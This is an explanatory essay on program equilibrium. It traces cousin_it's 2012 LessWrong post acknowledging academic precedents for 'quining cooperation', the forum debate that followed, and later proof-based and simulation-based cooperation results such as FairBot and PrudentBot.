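# Program equilibrium and the novelty of LessWrong decision theory: cousin_it's 2012 post and the debate it opened

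## The 2012 post and what it reported

Program equilibrium is a game theory concept for games in which each player submits a computer program, and the programs can read each other's source code before choosing a move. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz published the idea in 2004. Some years later, members of the web forum LessWrong independently worked out its central example and named it "quining cooperation". On 30 July 2012 one of them, Vladimir Slepnev, who wrote under the name cousin_it, told the forum that game theorists had published the idea eight years earlier. His post, *AI cooperation is already studied in academia as “program equilibrium”* (2012), was a few lines long, but it raised an awkward question about how much of the forum's work on decision theory was new.

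### Programs that read each other's code

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each gets 2 points. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. A player therefore gets one more point by defecting, whatever the other does. If both players follow this reasoning, they get 1 each, although both would prefer 2. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices where neither player can gain by changing only their own choice.

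In a program game, each player submits a program instead of choosing a move. The program takes the other program's source code as input and returns a move. The payoffs stay the same. One such program cooperates if the opponent's source code exactly matches its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, both get 2. If one player switches to a different program, the texts no longer match, so the other player's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither player gains by switching, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium.

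Readers can easily miss that the equilibrium is in the choice of program. In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating still never beats defecting. When cousin_it circulated a draft on the subject, one reader urged him to explain this distinction at the start, because newcomers would otherwise think he was discussing the choice between cooperating and defecting.

The forum calls the trick "quining cooperation", after the quine, a program that outputs its own source code. A program that looks for its own copy needs a way to refer to its own text, and the standard techniques for writing quines provide one. Morpheus's LessWrong wiki entry, *Quining Cooperation*, defines the term as a variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which players can cooperate "whenever their decision processes are symmetric". This definition covers more cases than the program just described, which would defect against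 a rival that differed only in the wording of one comment.

LessWrong began with people commenting on Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing, as cousin_it wrote in *Should you try to do good work on LW?* (2012). The Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, sponsored much of forum members' work on decision theory. It was later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

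Two proposals dominated that work, both rivals to causal decision theory (CDT), the rule of choosing the act with the best expected causal effects. Under Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory (TDT), an agent chooses as if it controlled the output of the computation it is running, wherever that computation runs. An agent that plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of itself should then cooperate, since the copy's move is the same output. Wei Dai, another member, proposed updateless decision theory (UDT), in which an agent picks the whole policy, from possible observations to actions, that looks best before it observes anything. Two programs with identical source code are about the simplest case for either theory, so the forum's theorists had good reason to start there.

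### Three papers and a caveat

cousin_it had stumbled on the academic work about a month before he announced it, and his post listed three papers. The first was Tennenholtz's "Program Equilibrium" of 2004, which he credited with the basic idea of programs that cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma by inspecting each other's source code. The second, Lance Fortnow's "Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time" of 2009, contained among other things an analogue of an idea that Benja Fallenstein had developed for correlated play, in which the programs link their random choices as if both had watched the same coin toss. The third was very recent. Peters and Szentes, in "Definable and Contractible Contracts" (2012), had studied quining cooperation for definable functions as well as computable ones, which takes in rules that a formal language can state precisely but that no program could calculate.

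The overlap extended beyond the basic idea, because an academic had also published something like Fallenstein's refinement of it.

cousin_it did not think that everything had gone. As far as he knew, academics had not discovered "Loebian cooperation", in which programs search for proofs about each other instead of comparing texts, or the formal models of UDT that forum members built afterwards. He added that he "might easily be wrong about that". The discovery had given him, he wrote, "a mini-crisis of faith, and a new appreciation of academia".

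### How two searches missed the papers

A commenter asked cousin_it whether he had searched the literature and failed, or had never looked. He replied that he had searched with the wrong keywords. At his request, Patrick LaVictoire, a postdoctoral researcher in mathematics, had also searched for earlier work on quining cooperation and found nothing. cousin_it found the papers later, while searching for something else. He did not remember exactly what, but thought he had been looking for work on decision-making with bounded computation time when he found Fortnow's paper.

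That account is easy to believe. The forum coined the term "quining cooperation", which shares no word with "program equilibrium", whereas Fortnow's title includes "computation time". Low expectations may also have been an obstacle. Another commenter went through the papers that cite Tennenholtz and suggested two, on "cognitive equilibrium" and on information leaks in games. The respondent replied that neither dealt with quining. He added that the earlier literature search had turned up plenty of papers proposing new equilibrium concepts, and that experience had taught him to expect little of them. Someone with that view could have skipped a title like "Program Equilibrium" without opening the paper.

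The caveat in the post has the same weakness. cousin_it had gone back to the same unfamiliar literature to look for the forum's next few results on UDT, and found nothing. He said he was not confident in this search and asked the commenter to try.

cousin_it had a practical reason to care, because he was writing up the forum's results as an academic paper, with the working title "Self-referential decision algorithms", and had posted sections of it for comment. The first theorem in the draft was the same as Tennenholtz's result, that the program game built on the Prisoner's Dilemma has a Nash equilibrium in which both players cooperate. The proof used the copy-checking program.

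One of the draft's readers pointed out that the theorem looked like a special case of a folk theorem in game theory. Under a folk theorem, players in a repeated game can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each of them more than they could guarantee themselves, because they can punish anyone who deviates. The reader believed the same should hold for a game played once if the players could see each other's code. cousin_it replied that he already had such a result, which he called "freaky fairness". Another member had shown that it failed with more than two players, but cousin_it believed it still held for two. Tennenholtz's paper also has a general theorem of this kind.

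The draft's later sections dealt with cooperation between programs whose text differs, and the forum's work on this did reach an academic audience. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) presented a version based on provability logic. Its six authors included LaVictoire, Fallenstein and Yudkowsky, but not cousin_it. Its subtitle begins with "Program Equilibrium", the phrase missing from LaVictoire's earlier search.

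### Whether a forum is the place for good work

On 5 July 2012, before he told anyone about the three papers, cousin_it published a post asking whether people should try to do good work on LessWrong at all. He had once encouraged it and was no longer sure. He did not mention Tennenholtz or program equilibrium, and disclosed only in the later post that finding the papers had been a large part of his motive.

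He granted that good work keeps its value wherever someone does it, but argued that the place largely determines what counts as good. Scientists judge a paper by the standards of science, while LessWrong readers judged a post against other LessWrong posts. A writer capable of more might be worse off for absorbing that standard. He contrasted the forum with places organised around a task. People who solve problems on Project Euler, a site of mathematical programming puzzles, upload data to the volunteer map OpenStreetMap, or publish a paper know where they stand relative to others. LessWrong had no such task and was unlikely to acquire one. He gave two examples of work that the forum did not push its writers to improve: his own mathematics, which mathematicians would have held to a higher standard, and the essays of Scott Alexander, who then posted as Yvain. He advised writers to cross-post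 to LessWrong if they must, but never to write important work exclusively for it.

RobertLumley replied that doing good work on LessWrong was still better than not doing it, and that most of the places where one might cross-post were smaller than LessWrong. gwern, another regular, asked whether either writer would have done the work at all without the forum, and argued that a more rigorous and prestigious community would be better only if other things were equal, which they never are. cousin_it conceded the point to both, but still thought that people whose work was already good by the forum's standards should probably move beyond it.

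The objection assumes that the work would not have been done without LessWrong, so its strength depends on the result in question. The assumption was false for quining cooperation, as cousin_it knew by then and his readers did not. A better search would have found the existing work and saved the effort of repeating it. If proof-based cooperation was new, gwern's question is much harder to dismiss, because the people who developed it had met through the forum and academics had not produced it in the eight years since Tennenholtz.

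Other replies were more practical. Scott Alexander said that he was heading for a career in medicine and blogged as a hobby, but that cousin_it should certainly try to publish formally if he really had a new insight into Gödel's theorem. Viliam_Bur thought the choice depended on the piece: a writer could post a rough version on LessWrong, collect feedback and then send an improved one elsewhere. private_messaging said that readers without mathematical training tend to check the prose between the equations, and that a mathematical text written to satisfy them will strike mathematicians as wordy and too informal. cousin_it's draft partly supports this. One reader, thinking about publication, praised its brevity but wanted precise definitions of "computer program" and "source code" before the first theorem, and cousin_it admitted that he had "no clue about academic writing".

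### Scholarship and the standing of academics

The July 30 announcement surprised gwern less than it had surprised its author. Gwern wrote that academics are terrible at marketing, so outsiders have to do the scholarship themselves. He described a similar embarrassment from the night before, when he opened an anthology on Buddhist philosophy and found that its first essay compared Nagarjuna's scepticism with that of Sextus Empiricus, along the lines of an essay he had been planning. He had also once reinvented longevity insurance. Another commenter was more cheerful about such discoveries, taking them as proof that someone with the same information had made the same leap.

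Someone then asked how to find out whether academics have already considered an idea, especially in an unfamiliar field. The advice was to try many different queries and to read promising papers for their discussion of background rather than their results. A search engine is of little use to someone who doesn't know the academic term for an idea, but a colleague who recognises the idea can quickly supply the term, which makes the rest easy. One participant admitted to usually skipping introductions to get to the "meat", and said this had caused them problems several times.

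A longer comment made the same point about colleagues more strongly. Its author argued that newcomers learn keywords and essential authors by joining a research group and picking up its "chalk board culture", which self-taught people do not get from books. LaVictoire's failed search suggests that cousin_it needed one acquaintance in the right specialty. LaVictoire was a working academic mathematician, but that did not help because the relevant conversation was among game theorists and computer scientists.

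Commenters also asked whether LessWrong's members had a low opinion of academics, and if so why. One suggested that members had seen too many bad examples of scholarship. Others partly blamed Yudkowsky. One of them said he had an unusually negative view of academia and little first-hand experience of it, especially at the elite level, and that his predictions had been too pessimistic about the Higgs boson, decision theory and the ability of leading machine-learning researchers. Nobody in the thread offered more than impressions. A low opinion of academics does not explain the missed papers well, because cousin_it searched the academic literature and, when he found nothing, asked a mathematician to search it again.

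The harshest critic of academics was a commenter who had skimmed hundreds of psychology papers, perhaps thousands, and complained that some studies should never have been run and that the field did not know what to measure. Someone replied in defense of psychologists' reliance on questionnaires, saying that researchers check whether ratings are stable over time and between raters, then test them against objective measures. The critic had meanwhile moved on to logic, decision theory and game theory, and found things there "not much better". In the same comment, however, the critic said that academics were not incompetent relative to anyone else, having found no group of people who could reliably solve new and alien problems. The critic later withdrew the comment.

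## What game theorists had already published

cousin_it's post traced the idea back to 2004, but it is at least twenty years older than that. The economist Preston McAfee published a program that cooperates only with its own copy in 1984, and J. V. Howard published another in 1988. Barasz and colleagues credit both. Each program always returns an answer, cooperates when it meets itself, and never cooperates with an opponent that defects. McAfee and Howard also both built their programs by quining, the technique that later gave the forum's version its name.

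### Code numbers before 2004

Nakayama's *Kinship-Recognition and Self-Sacrifice in Prisoners' Dilemma*, dated December 1999, describes Howard's set-up. Each program receives its opponent's code as a Gödel number, a single whole number that encodes a text. It does not receive its own number, so it is not obvious that a program could recognise its own copy. Howard showed that one could by writing out the algorithm, once in English and once in a programming language. Ariel Rubinstein included verbal versions in a 1998 book, along with several applications to players of limited rationality.

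One way to build such a program is to write a template with a gap in it. The template's instructions are to take the text in the gap, insert a copy of that text into the text's own gap, compare the result with the opponent's code, and cooperate if they match. The programmer then fills the gap with the template itself. When the program runs, it repeats this insertion, which produces its own complete source code.

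Ken Binmore, another game theorist of the 1980s, considered games in which Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer program, stand in for the players. He wrote that such a game could be "prefixed by an exchange of the players' Gödel numbers". He wanted rational players to be able to exploit opponents who play badly, rather than assume that everyone reasons as they do. Barasz and colleagues note that he nevertheless rejected cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma as irrational.

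### The same theorem twice

In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) drew on a 1945 report by John von Neumann, which explained that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. In his example, two programmers must each decide whether to open their disk space to public use. Each would like the other to share while keeping their own space private, which makes the situation a Prisoner's Dilemma. He let them submit programs in a small language without loops, so every program halts, and assigned a very bad payoff to anyone who submits a faulty program.

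His paper centres on a copy-checking program, K, which cooperates with copies of itself and defects against every other program. Two copies of K get 2 each. If one player switches to another program, K defects against it, and that player gets at most 1. Randomising does not help, because the average payoff against a defector lies between 0 and 1. Getting 3 would require defecting while K cooperates, but K cooperates only with its own copies, which also cooperate.

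Theorem 1 in cousin_it's 2012 draft is the same as Tennenholtz's theorem, with the same program and the same comparison of payoffs in its proof. The only difference is how the program gets its own text. Tennenholtz built the comparison of program texts into his programming language, whereas cousin_it's program reconstructs its text by quining. Quining makes the draft closer to McAfee and Howard than to the Tennenholtz paper cousin_it found, but it does not make the theorem new.

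Tennenholtz may have rediscovered the program himself. His bibliography doesn't include McAfee, Binmore, or Rubinstein's 1998 book, though he mentions that "Howard and Danielson" had discussed conditional moves in the Prisoner's Dilemma and refers readers to an online encyclopedia for an overview. His clearest addition was to treat the choice of program as a game itself, with equilibria that other theorists could then study. Mutual cooperation is one equilibrium, but two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, since neither player gains by switching alone.

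### A folk theorem for a game played once

The same method works in any finite game, with any number of players. Tennenholtz defines a player's threat point as the lowest payoff the others can force on that player when the player responds as well as possible. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it is 1. He proves that if a set of strategies gives every player at least their threat point, some program equilibrium produces it.

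To support a given outcome, all players submit the same program, which lists each player's part in the agreed outcome and in punishing any other player. The program compares the submitted texts. If they all match, it plays its owner's part in the agreed outcome. If one player's text differs, it plays its owner's part in holding that player to their threat point, so a lone deviator cannot gain. In a repeated game, players can punish a deviation only in later rounds, but here the programs detect it before anyone moves.

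The theorem supports mediocre outcomes as well as good ones. Suppose the agreed plan in the Prisoner's Dilemma is for each program to cooperate with probability one half. Each player then averages 1.5, which is less than the 2 from mutual cooperation but more than the 1 from mutual defection, so the plan is also an equilibrium.

Tennenholtz summarises the result as covering all "feasible and individually rational" payoffs. The usual folk theorem for repeated games counts every weighted average of the game's outcomes as feasible, but he counts a payoff as feasible only if the players can produce it with mixed strategies, each randomising separately. In a footnote, he leaves mixtures of programs for further study.

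The restriction matters when two people, Ann and Bob, want to meet but prefer different places. If both go to the first place, Ann gets 2 and Bob gets 1, and these payoffs are reversed if both go to the second. If they go to different places, both get 0. With a shared coin they could always meet, at the first place on heads and the second on tails, and each would average 1.5.

Now suppose they randomise independently, with Ann going to the first place with probability p and Bob with probability q. Ann averages 2pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), and Bob averages pq + 2(1 − p)(1 − q). These are equal only if pq = (1 − p)(1 − q), that is, if p + q = 1. Each then gets 3p(1 − p), which is largest when p is one half. The best equal payoff is 0.75, half of what they get with the coin, because they miss each other half the time.

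### Making a coin out of two programs

Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, removed the restriction for two-player games, without relying on an outside coin. In the meeting game, each player privately picks 0 or 1 at random and writes it into the program before submitting it. If the programs match in every other respect, they compare the digits and choose the first place if the digits are equal and the second if they differ. The two results are equally likely, so each player averages 1.5. Ann gains nothing by always writing 0, because Bob's random digit keeps the chances equal.

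Their general construction replaces the digit with a random number between 0 and 1. Each player submits one such number, a description of the joint plan and a fallback move. If the descriptions agree, the devices add the two numbers and use the fractional part of the sum to select an outcome. If the descriptions differ, each device plays its fallback move, which its owner has drawn at random from the strategy that best punishes the other player.

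Players whose commitment devices can read each other can achieve more than they could with a public coin alone. In one of Kalai and colleagues' examples, two players each choose to fight or relinquish. They get 2 each if both fight and nothing if both relinquish, while a lone fighter gets 10 and the other player gets 0. Fighting is better whatever the other player does, so a player chosen by a public coin toss to relinquish would fight anyway. With conditional commitments, the players can average 5 each. If they randomise independently and receive equal average payoffs, they can get at most 3⅛ each.

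Fortnow (2008), in *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, borrowed the technique for correlated play from a 2007 manuscript of this work and applied it to arbitrary Turing machines instead of loop-free programs. To discourage endless computation, he multiplied a player's payoff by a number slightly below 1 for every step the player's program takes, and gave nothing to a player whose program never halts. His programs carry random strings of digits, which they combine to choose an outcome. cousin_it recognised this as an analogue of Fallenstein's idea.

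The punishments in Fortnow's model are also harsher. The players may pick their programs at random, but each program must itself be deterministic. A program that receives an unfamiliar text can therefore simulate it and choose the most damaging reply to its move. In the meeting game, Ann can guarantee herself an average of ⅔ if her program can flip a coin that Bob's cannot predict. In Fortnow's version, Bob's program can always go wherever Ann's does not, which leaves her with 0. A stronger threat supports more outcomes, so his folk theorem reaches payoffs below the earlier threat points. His payoffs are approximate because even the equilibrium programs lose a little of their payoff to running time.

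Fortnow also found an equilibrium in a game that has none in the ordinary sense. Two players each name a whole number, the larger number wins $100, and a tie splits the money. Whatever number one player names, the other can do better by naming a higher one. In Fortnow's solution, both programs name 1 when they recognise each other. Against any other program, each simulates its opponent and names the opponent's number plus one. Each player gets almost $50.

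### Contracts beyond computation

*Definable and Contractible Contracts* (Peters and Szentes, 2012) approached the problem through contracts that depend on other contracts. The working version, circulated in January 2009, builds its argument on an example from tax law. Pennsylvania exempts residents of another state from its tax if that state has a "reciprocal" agreement. Defining "reciprocal" leads to a regress, in which one state exempts any state that exempts any state that exempts, and so on. Peters and Szentes end the regress with the same template trick, using a contract that contains a gap for a code number and filling the gap with the number of that same gapped contract.

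Their contracts can be any functions that a formula of arithmetic defines. For example, a formula can express the condition that a given program eventually halts, although no program can decide this correctly in all cases. One advantage is that every contract has a definite result, so the model needs neither a ban on loops nor a penalty for running forever.

The other gain they claim is that a contract can depend on what the opponent's contract does, however that contract is worded. This is true if the opponent's contract is an ordinary program, since a formula can state that two programs always give the same answer. The claim is too strong if it covers all definable contracts. For any sentence of arithmetic, one can write a contract that behaves like a chosen model contract if the sentence is true and differently if it is false. A contract that could distinguish every equivalent of the model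 from all other contracts could therefore distinguish true sentences of arithmetic from false ones, and Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic can do that.

The wider class of contracts adds little for the Prisoner's Dilemma. Peters and Szentes point out that the contracts in their folk theorem are computable, so a reader who insists on programs can consider only those. They saw their main contribution as the treatment of players with private information, where they show that contracts of this kind support fewer outcomes than a central designer could arrange.

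### The forum's version for general games

cousin_it had his own result for general games before he wrote the draft. He said that a passing remark by Yudkowsky about AIs that know each other's source code had prompted the work. In *Freaky Fairness* he considered games with any number of players who can pay one another afterwards. His program treats exact copies of itself as friends and everything else as enemies. If there are only friends, they play for the highest total payoff and divide it by the Shapley value, a standard formula that pays players according to what they add, on average, to the coalitions they might join. If there are enemies, the friends hold the enemies' combined payoff as low as they can.

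This is Tennenholtz's method of matching and punishment with two additions. First, cousin_it's program selects one outcome and specifies how to divide the proceeds, whereas the folk theorem supports many outcomes and does not help players choose among them. Second, he claimed that no group of players could gain by deviating together. Game theorists call an equilibrium with that property strong, and not every Nash equilibrium has it.

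The stronger claim was false. In *Freaky unfairness*, a forum member named benelliott described a game in which three players each nominate someone, possibly themselves, and anyone with two nominations wins $300. Copies of cousin_it's program would nominate one player and split the prize into $100 each. But two players can submit different programs, nominate one of themselves and take $150 each, and the third cannot stop them. A better formula for dividing the money would not help, because any division of $300 among three people leaves some pair with less than the $300 they could win together.

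cousin_it accepted the correction in January 2011. Commenters later established that it was narrower than it first looked: a lone deviator still gains nothing, so the three copies remain in an ordinary Nash equilibrium. With two players the coalition problem does not arise, because the only possible coalition is both of them and they already get the highest total. Academics had reached this question too. Barasz and colleagues credit Dov Monderer and Tennenholtz with work on strong equilibria, which dates from 2006.

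### One changed comment

In the discussion of *Freaky Fairness*, cousin_it joked that, on a very naive reading of his post, all futuristic AIs would have to adopt the same coding convention, and asked whether it would be tabs or spaces. K does have this weakness. If two players submit K but one of them adds a comment or renames a variable, the texts no longer match, so both programs defect and the players get 1 each instead of 2, although both meant to cooperate.

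Nakayama had noticed this by 1999. He designed programs that recognise a wider family of "kin", but proved that none of them can recognise members of another such family. Oesterheld, in *Robust program equilibrium* (2018), calls Tennenholtz's cooperative equilibrium, which relies on exact matching, "fragile and unlikely to be realized in practice". *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2025) describes Tennenholtz's constructions as "very brittle".

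Players could agree on the text beforehand, but strangers may have no chance to. Kalai and colleagues imagine a buyer and a seller in an estate agent's office full of contracts, where a sale goes through only if both sign the same one. They find it hard to believe that the two would choose the same contract without talking first. A programmer could instead give the program a list of other texts to accept. Barasz and colleagues observe that the programmer must then work out in advance which opponents deserve cooperation, and the program still defects against any suitable partner missing from the list.

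## What proof-searching programs added

The obvious remedy for the brittleness of copy-checking is to run the opponent's program and copy its move, so that the decision depends on the opponent's behaviour instead of its text. But two programs that do this never finish, because each runs the other, which runs the first again. In 2010 cousin_it proposed avoiding this loop by having a program search for a mathematical proof about the opponent's move instead of running the opponent. This became the "Loebian cooperation" that he still believed to be new in 2012.

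### Löb's theorem

The method rests on a theorem about formal proof that the logician M. H. Löb published in 1955. Take a formal system that includes Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Proofs can be coded as numbers, so the system can express statements about its own proofs. Write □P for "the system has a proof of P". Löb's theorem is then:

*If the system proves □P → P, it also proves P.*

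By Löb's theorem, if the system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P. This is surprising because "if P is provable, then P is true" sounds harmless for any P. When P is 0 = 1, a system that proved "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" would also prove 0 = 1, so a consistent system cannot prove that conditional. It therefore cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

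The proof uses a self-referring sentence L, which logicians build much as programmers write a quine. L is equivalent to "if L is provable, then P".

1. Suppose L is provable. The system can check that proof, so it also proves □L. From L and □L it proves P. Therefore □L → □P.
2. The theorem assumes □P → P. Therefore □L → P.
3. Step 2 is equivalent to L, so the system has now proved L.
4. Having proved L, the system can prove □L, and step 2 then gives P.

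### From provable cooperation to actual cooperation

Barasz and colleagues use the name FairBot for a program that cooperates if it finds a proof that the other program cooperates, and otherwise defects. For two such programs, let A be the statement that the first cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first.

1. From the two programs' code, □B → A and □A → B.
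2. A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of A and a proof of B. If mutual cooperation is provable, each program therefore finds the proof it needs, and both cooperate. In symbols, □(A and B) → (A and B).
3. Peano arithmetic can itself prove step 2, which uses only the code and elementary facts about proofs.
4. By Löb's theorem, with "A and B" in place of P, Peano arithmetic proves "A and B".

A proof of mutual cooperation therefore exists. Both searches succeed, and each player gets 2.

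Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reports that he had seen dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists face a version of this question, and that all of them, himself included, at first wrongly expected both programs to defect. They reasoned that each program would wait for the other to commit, so both searches would fail.

The programs avoid mutual defection, which looks just as consistent with their code, because they need a proof to cooperate but not to defect. Caspar Oesterheld, a computer scientist who works on program equilibrium, explained this in a February 2026 interview with Daniel Filan, *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*. By Löb's theorem, the programs make whichever move the programmers tie to a proof. If the programmers swap the two labels, so that each program defects on finding a proof that the other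 defects, the same argument shows that both defect.

The argument uses only the two implications in step 1, so it doesn't require comparing the two programs' texts. The implications hold whatever the programming language, variable names or comments. The programs can even search for proofs in different formal systems, provided that both systems contain a common core strong enough for the argument.

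FairBot is also safe from exploitation. It cooperates only after finding a proof that its opponent cooperates, so if Peano arithmetic proves only truths, the opponent does cooperate. The opponent therefore gets 2 if FairBot cooperates and at most 1 if FairBot defects. Since no opponent can do better than 2, and another FairBot gets 2, a pair of FairBots is a program equilibrium.

### From a forum puzzle to a published theorem

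The puzzle that cousin_it posted in 2010 used a slightly different test. Each program checked every proof up to an enormous length and cooperated if it found one showing that both programs would make the same move. He wanted to formalise a Prisoner's Dilemma strategy of Yudkowsky's that the forum's members could previously make work only for identical programs. He thought he had a proof that the two programs would cooperate, but warned that he had studied the subject for only four days. Several commenters objected that the search would be circular, or would end without finding a proof and return the default move.

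His 2012 draft tried to say exactly which programs cooperate in this way. He had first wanted to prove that the cooperation survives minor changes to a program, and found this hard to state. If a minor change is one that leaves the program's behaviour against every opponent the same, exact-copy cooperation survives minor changes too, by definition. He therefore defined a set of programs, Coop(N), by what a formal theory can prove about them. A program belongs to the set if it meets two conditions:

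- It never cooperates with a program that defects against it.
- The theory can prove, in at most N symbols, that the program cooperates with any opponent for which there is a short enough proof that the two make the same move. "Short enough" means at most F(N) symbols, where F is a function he chose to make the argument work.

Any two members of Coop(N) cooperate with each other and form a Nash equilibrium of the program game. The proof needs a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. In the draft's version, each N has a computable limit L(N). If the theory proves in at most N symbols that "if S has a proof of at most L(N) symbols, then S is true", it also proves S. Two members together supply about 2N symbols of proof, so cousin_it set F(N) to L(2N).

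He had not yet written out a proof of the bounded theorem. One reader pointed out that joining the two members' proofs takes extra symbols, and that proof lengths depend on how efficiently proofs can be written in the theory. cousin_it accepted both corrections. In 2012 the idea was sound and most of the argument was in place, but nobody on the forum had turned it into a finished paper.

The published version came out of a MIRI workshop in Berkeley in April 2013. Barasz and colleagues credit Slepnev's unpublished draft with the first proof that FairBot cooperates with itself, and they reproduce the proof with his permission. They dropped the limits on proof length, which made the mathematics much cleaner. Strictly speaking, their FairBot is a logical formula rather than a program, because no program can decide in every case whether a proof exists.

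"Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma" gives a general theory of "modal agents", programs whose moves depend only on what is provable about the opponent's moves against them and against certain simpler agents. An algorithm can compute how any two modal agents play each other, and two of the paper's authors wrote software that does this. The paper also proves that a modal agent treats two opponents alike if they provably behave alike against everyone. This property makes precise the stability that cousin_it had struggled to define. The program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself lacks this property.

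### The closest academic work

cousin_it's claim of priority faces its hardest test in a paper by three computer scientists, van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, *Program equilibrium: a program reasoning approach*. Its print date of 2013 is misleading. The journal received it in December 2010 and published it online on 11 December 2011, more than seven months before cousin_it's announcement. An earlier version for the LOFT conference dates from 2010, the year of his puzzle.

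The paper also aims to replace the comparison of program texts. Its programs are decision trees with conditions on the other player's behaviour, such as "I cooperate if he cooperates". A player can word the condition differently without changing the result. The authors call an outcome coherent if each player's move agrees with the condition in their program.

If two programs each cooperate exactly when the other does, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both coherent outcomes, and the theory does not choose between them. Other pairs have no coherent outcome. If one program is meant to match the other's move and the other is meant to do the opposite, no pair of moves satisfies both. Barasz and colleagues criticise the approach because a set of conditions with several solutions or none does not determine what a computer should do. Van der Hoek and his co-authors answer that ordinary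 games can also have several Nash equilibria.

They come closest to the forum's result with the condition "if I cooperate, he cooperates". They state that when two programs use it, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both still coherent, but by their own definition only mutual cooperation is. If both programs defected, the condition would be trivially true because neither cooperated, so both should have cooperated. Against a program that always defects, no outcome is coherent, because if the program using the condition cooperates, the condition is false and it should have defected, and if it defects, the condition is true and it should have cooperated.

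Proof search removes this contradiction. A program that cooperates only if it finds a proof of "if I cooperate, he cooperates" finds none against a program that always defects, so it defects. The academic paper anticipated the aim of cooperation between differently worded programs, but it contains neither Löb's theorem nor any argument that picks out cooperation. On this comparison, cousin_it's claim was right. Oesterheld's *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) likewise traces FairBot to Slepnev's unpublished work.

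### Defecting against unconditional cooperators

FairBot gets 2 against a program that always cooperates, although it could get 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to take the extra point. It cooperates only if it can prove both that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot and that the opponent defects against a program that always defects. An unconditional cooperator fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, because they pass both tests.

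The second proof needs a stronger formal system. Proving that FairBot defects against a constant defector requires showing that there is no proof that the defector cooperates. If Peano arithmetic were inconsistent, it would prove every statement, including that one, so the conclusion depends on its consistency, which Peano arithmetic cannot prove. PrudentBot therefore runs its second search in Peano arithmetic with an added axiom stating that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Without that axiom, PrudentBot could not cooperate even with itself.

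Barasz and colleagues justify exploiting a program that always cooperates with the example of someone with a cold who is deciding whether to stay at home. The virus could have mutated and put its host in hospital, with a small chance of a wider outbreak, but it did not. Their situation has the structure of a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus always cooperates, yet nobody would infect their friends to repay it.

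The case for defecting against a program that always cooperates is weaker when a person has chosen that program. Oesterheld described to Filan a player who picks at random from a list. The first program on the list always cooperates, the second cooperates only with programs that cooperate with the first, and so on. A program that meets the first may be inside a test that the second is running, and if it defects there, the second won't cooperate with it. PrudentBot's test also checks only how the opponent treats a different program, when what matters is whether the opponent would still cooperate if PrudentBot defected.

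No program can do best against every opponent, because someone can always write an opponent that punishes that particular program. Barasz and colleagues' result is still useful for distinguishing cooperation that depends on a prediction of the other player's move from cooperation that would happen regardless.

### Programs with limits

A real program has to stop searching for proofs eventually. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, the step that cousin_it's draft left unproved. Suppose a statement p(k) depends on a number k, and a formal system proves that, for every k, if p(k) has a proof within a certain length, then p(k) is true. If the permitted length grows fast enough with k, the system proves p(k) for every k above some threshold.

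It follows that two FairBots cooperate if their limits are large enough, even if the limits differ, and defect if their limits are too small to complete any proof. Critch also shows that cooperation occurs, with large enough limits, between any two programs from a wider class, whose allowance for proof length grows with the length of the opponent's code. These results extended Löbian cooperation to actual programs, though not practical ones. Critch's example of an extremely large limit is 10¹⁰⁰ characters.

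### Simulation instead of proof

In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld presented a much simpler program. With a small probability ε, it cooperates without looking at its opponent. Otherwise it simulates the opponent's program playing against it and copies the opponent's move. When two such programs meet, they start a chain of simulations. Each run has probability ε of being the last, so the chain averages 20 runs when ε = 0.05. The last run cooperates, and every earlier one copies it.

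However, this program can be exploited slightly. A constant defector gets 3 against it with probability 0.05 and 1 otherwise, an average of 1.1. This is still less than the 2 it would get by cooperating. With these payoffs, the equilibrium holds for any ε up to one half.

The table shows the average payoff each program earns against three opponents.

| Program | Opponent always cooperates | Opponent always defects | Reworded version of itself |
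|---|---|---|---|
| Exact-copy program | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Simulating program, ε = 0.05 | 2 | 0.95 | 2 |

Proof search added ways for players to reach an existing equilibrium payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma without agreeing on a program's exact text. It added no new equilibrium payoff, since all four programs get 2 against an exact copy. In most papers in this area, the case for this kind of robustness is informal. Oesterheld told Filan that a game theorist who visited his poster at the AAAI conference found it strange that nobody had made robustness part of the definition of equilibrium.

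Oesterheld showed in 2022 that programs built by these different methods also cooperate with each other. FairBot cooperates with the simulating program if it can prove that the simulator will cooperate. The simulator either cooperates by chance or copies FairBot's move, so it cooperates whenever FairBot does. Therefore, if the simulator's cooperation is provable, the simulator cooperates, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. PrudentBot needs an adjustment, because the simulator sometimes cooperates with a program that always defects. For ε = 0.05, PrudentBot must accept opponents that defect against that program at least 95% of the time, or use a lower threshold. The exact-copy program remains incompatible with all of them.

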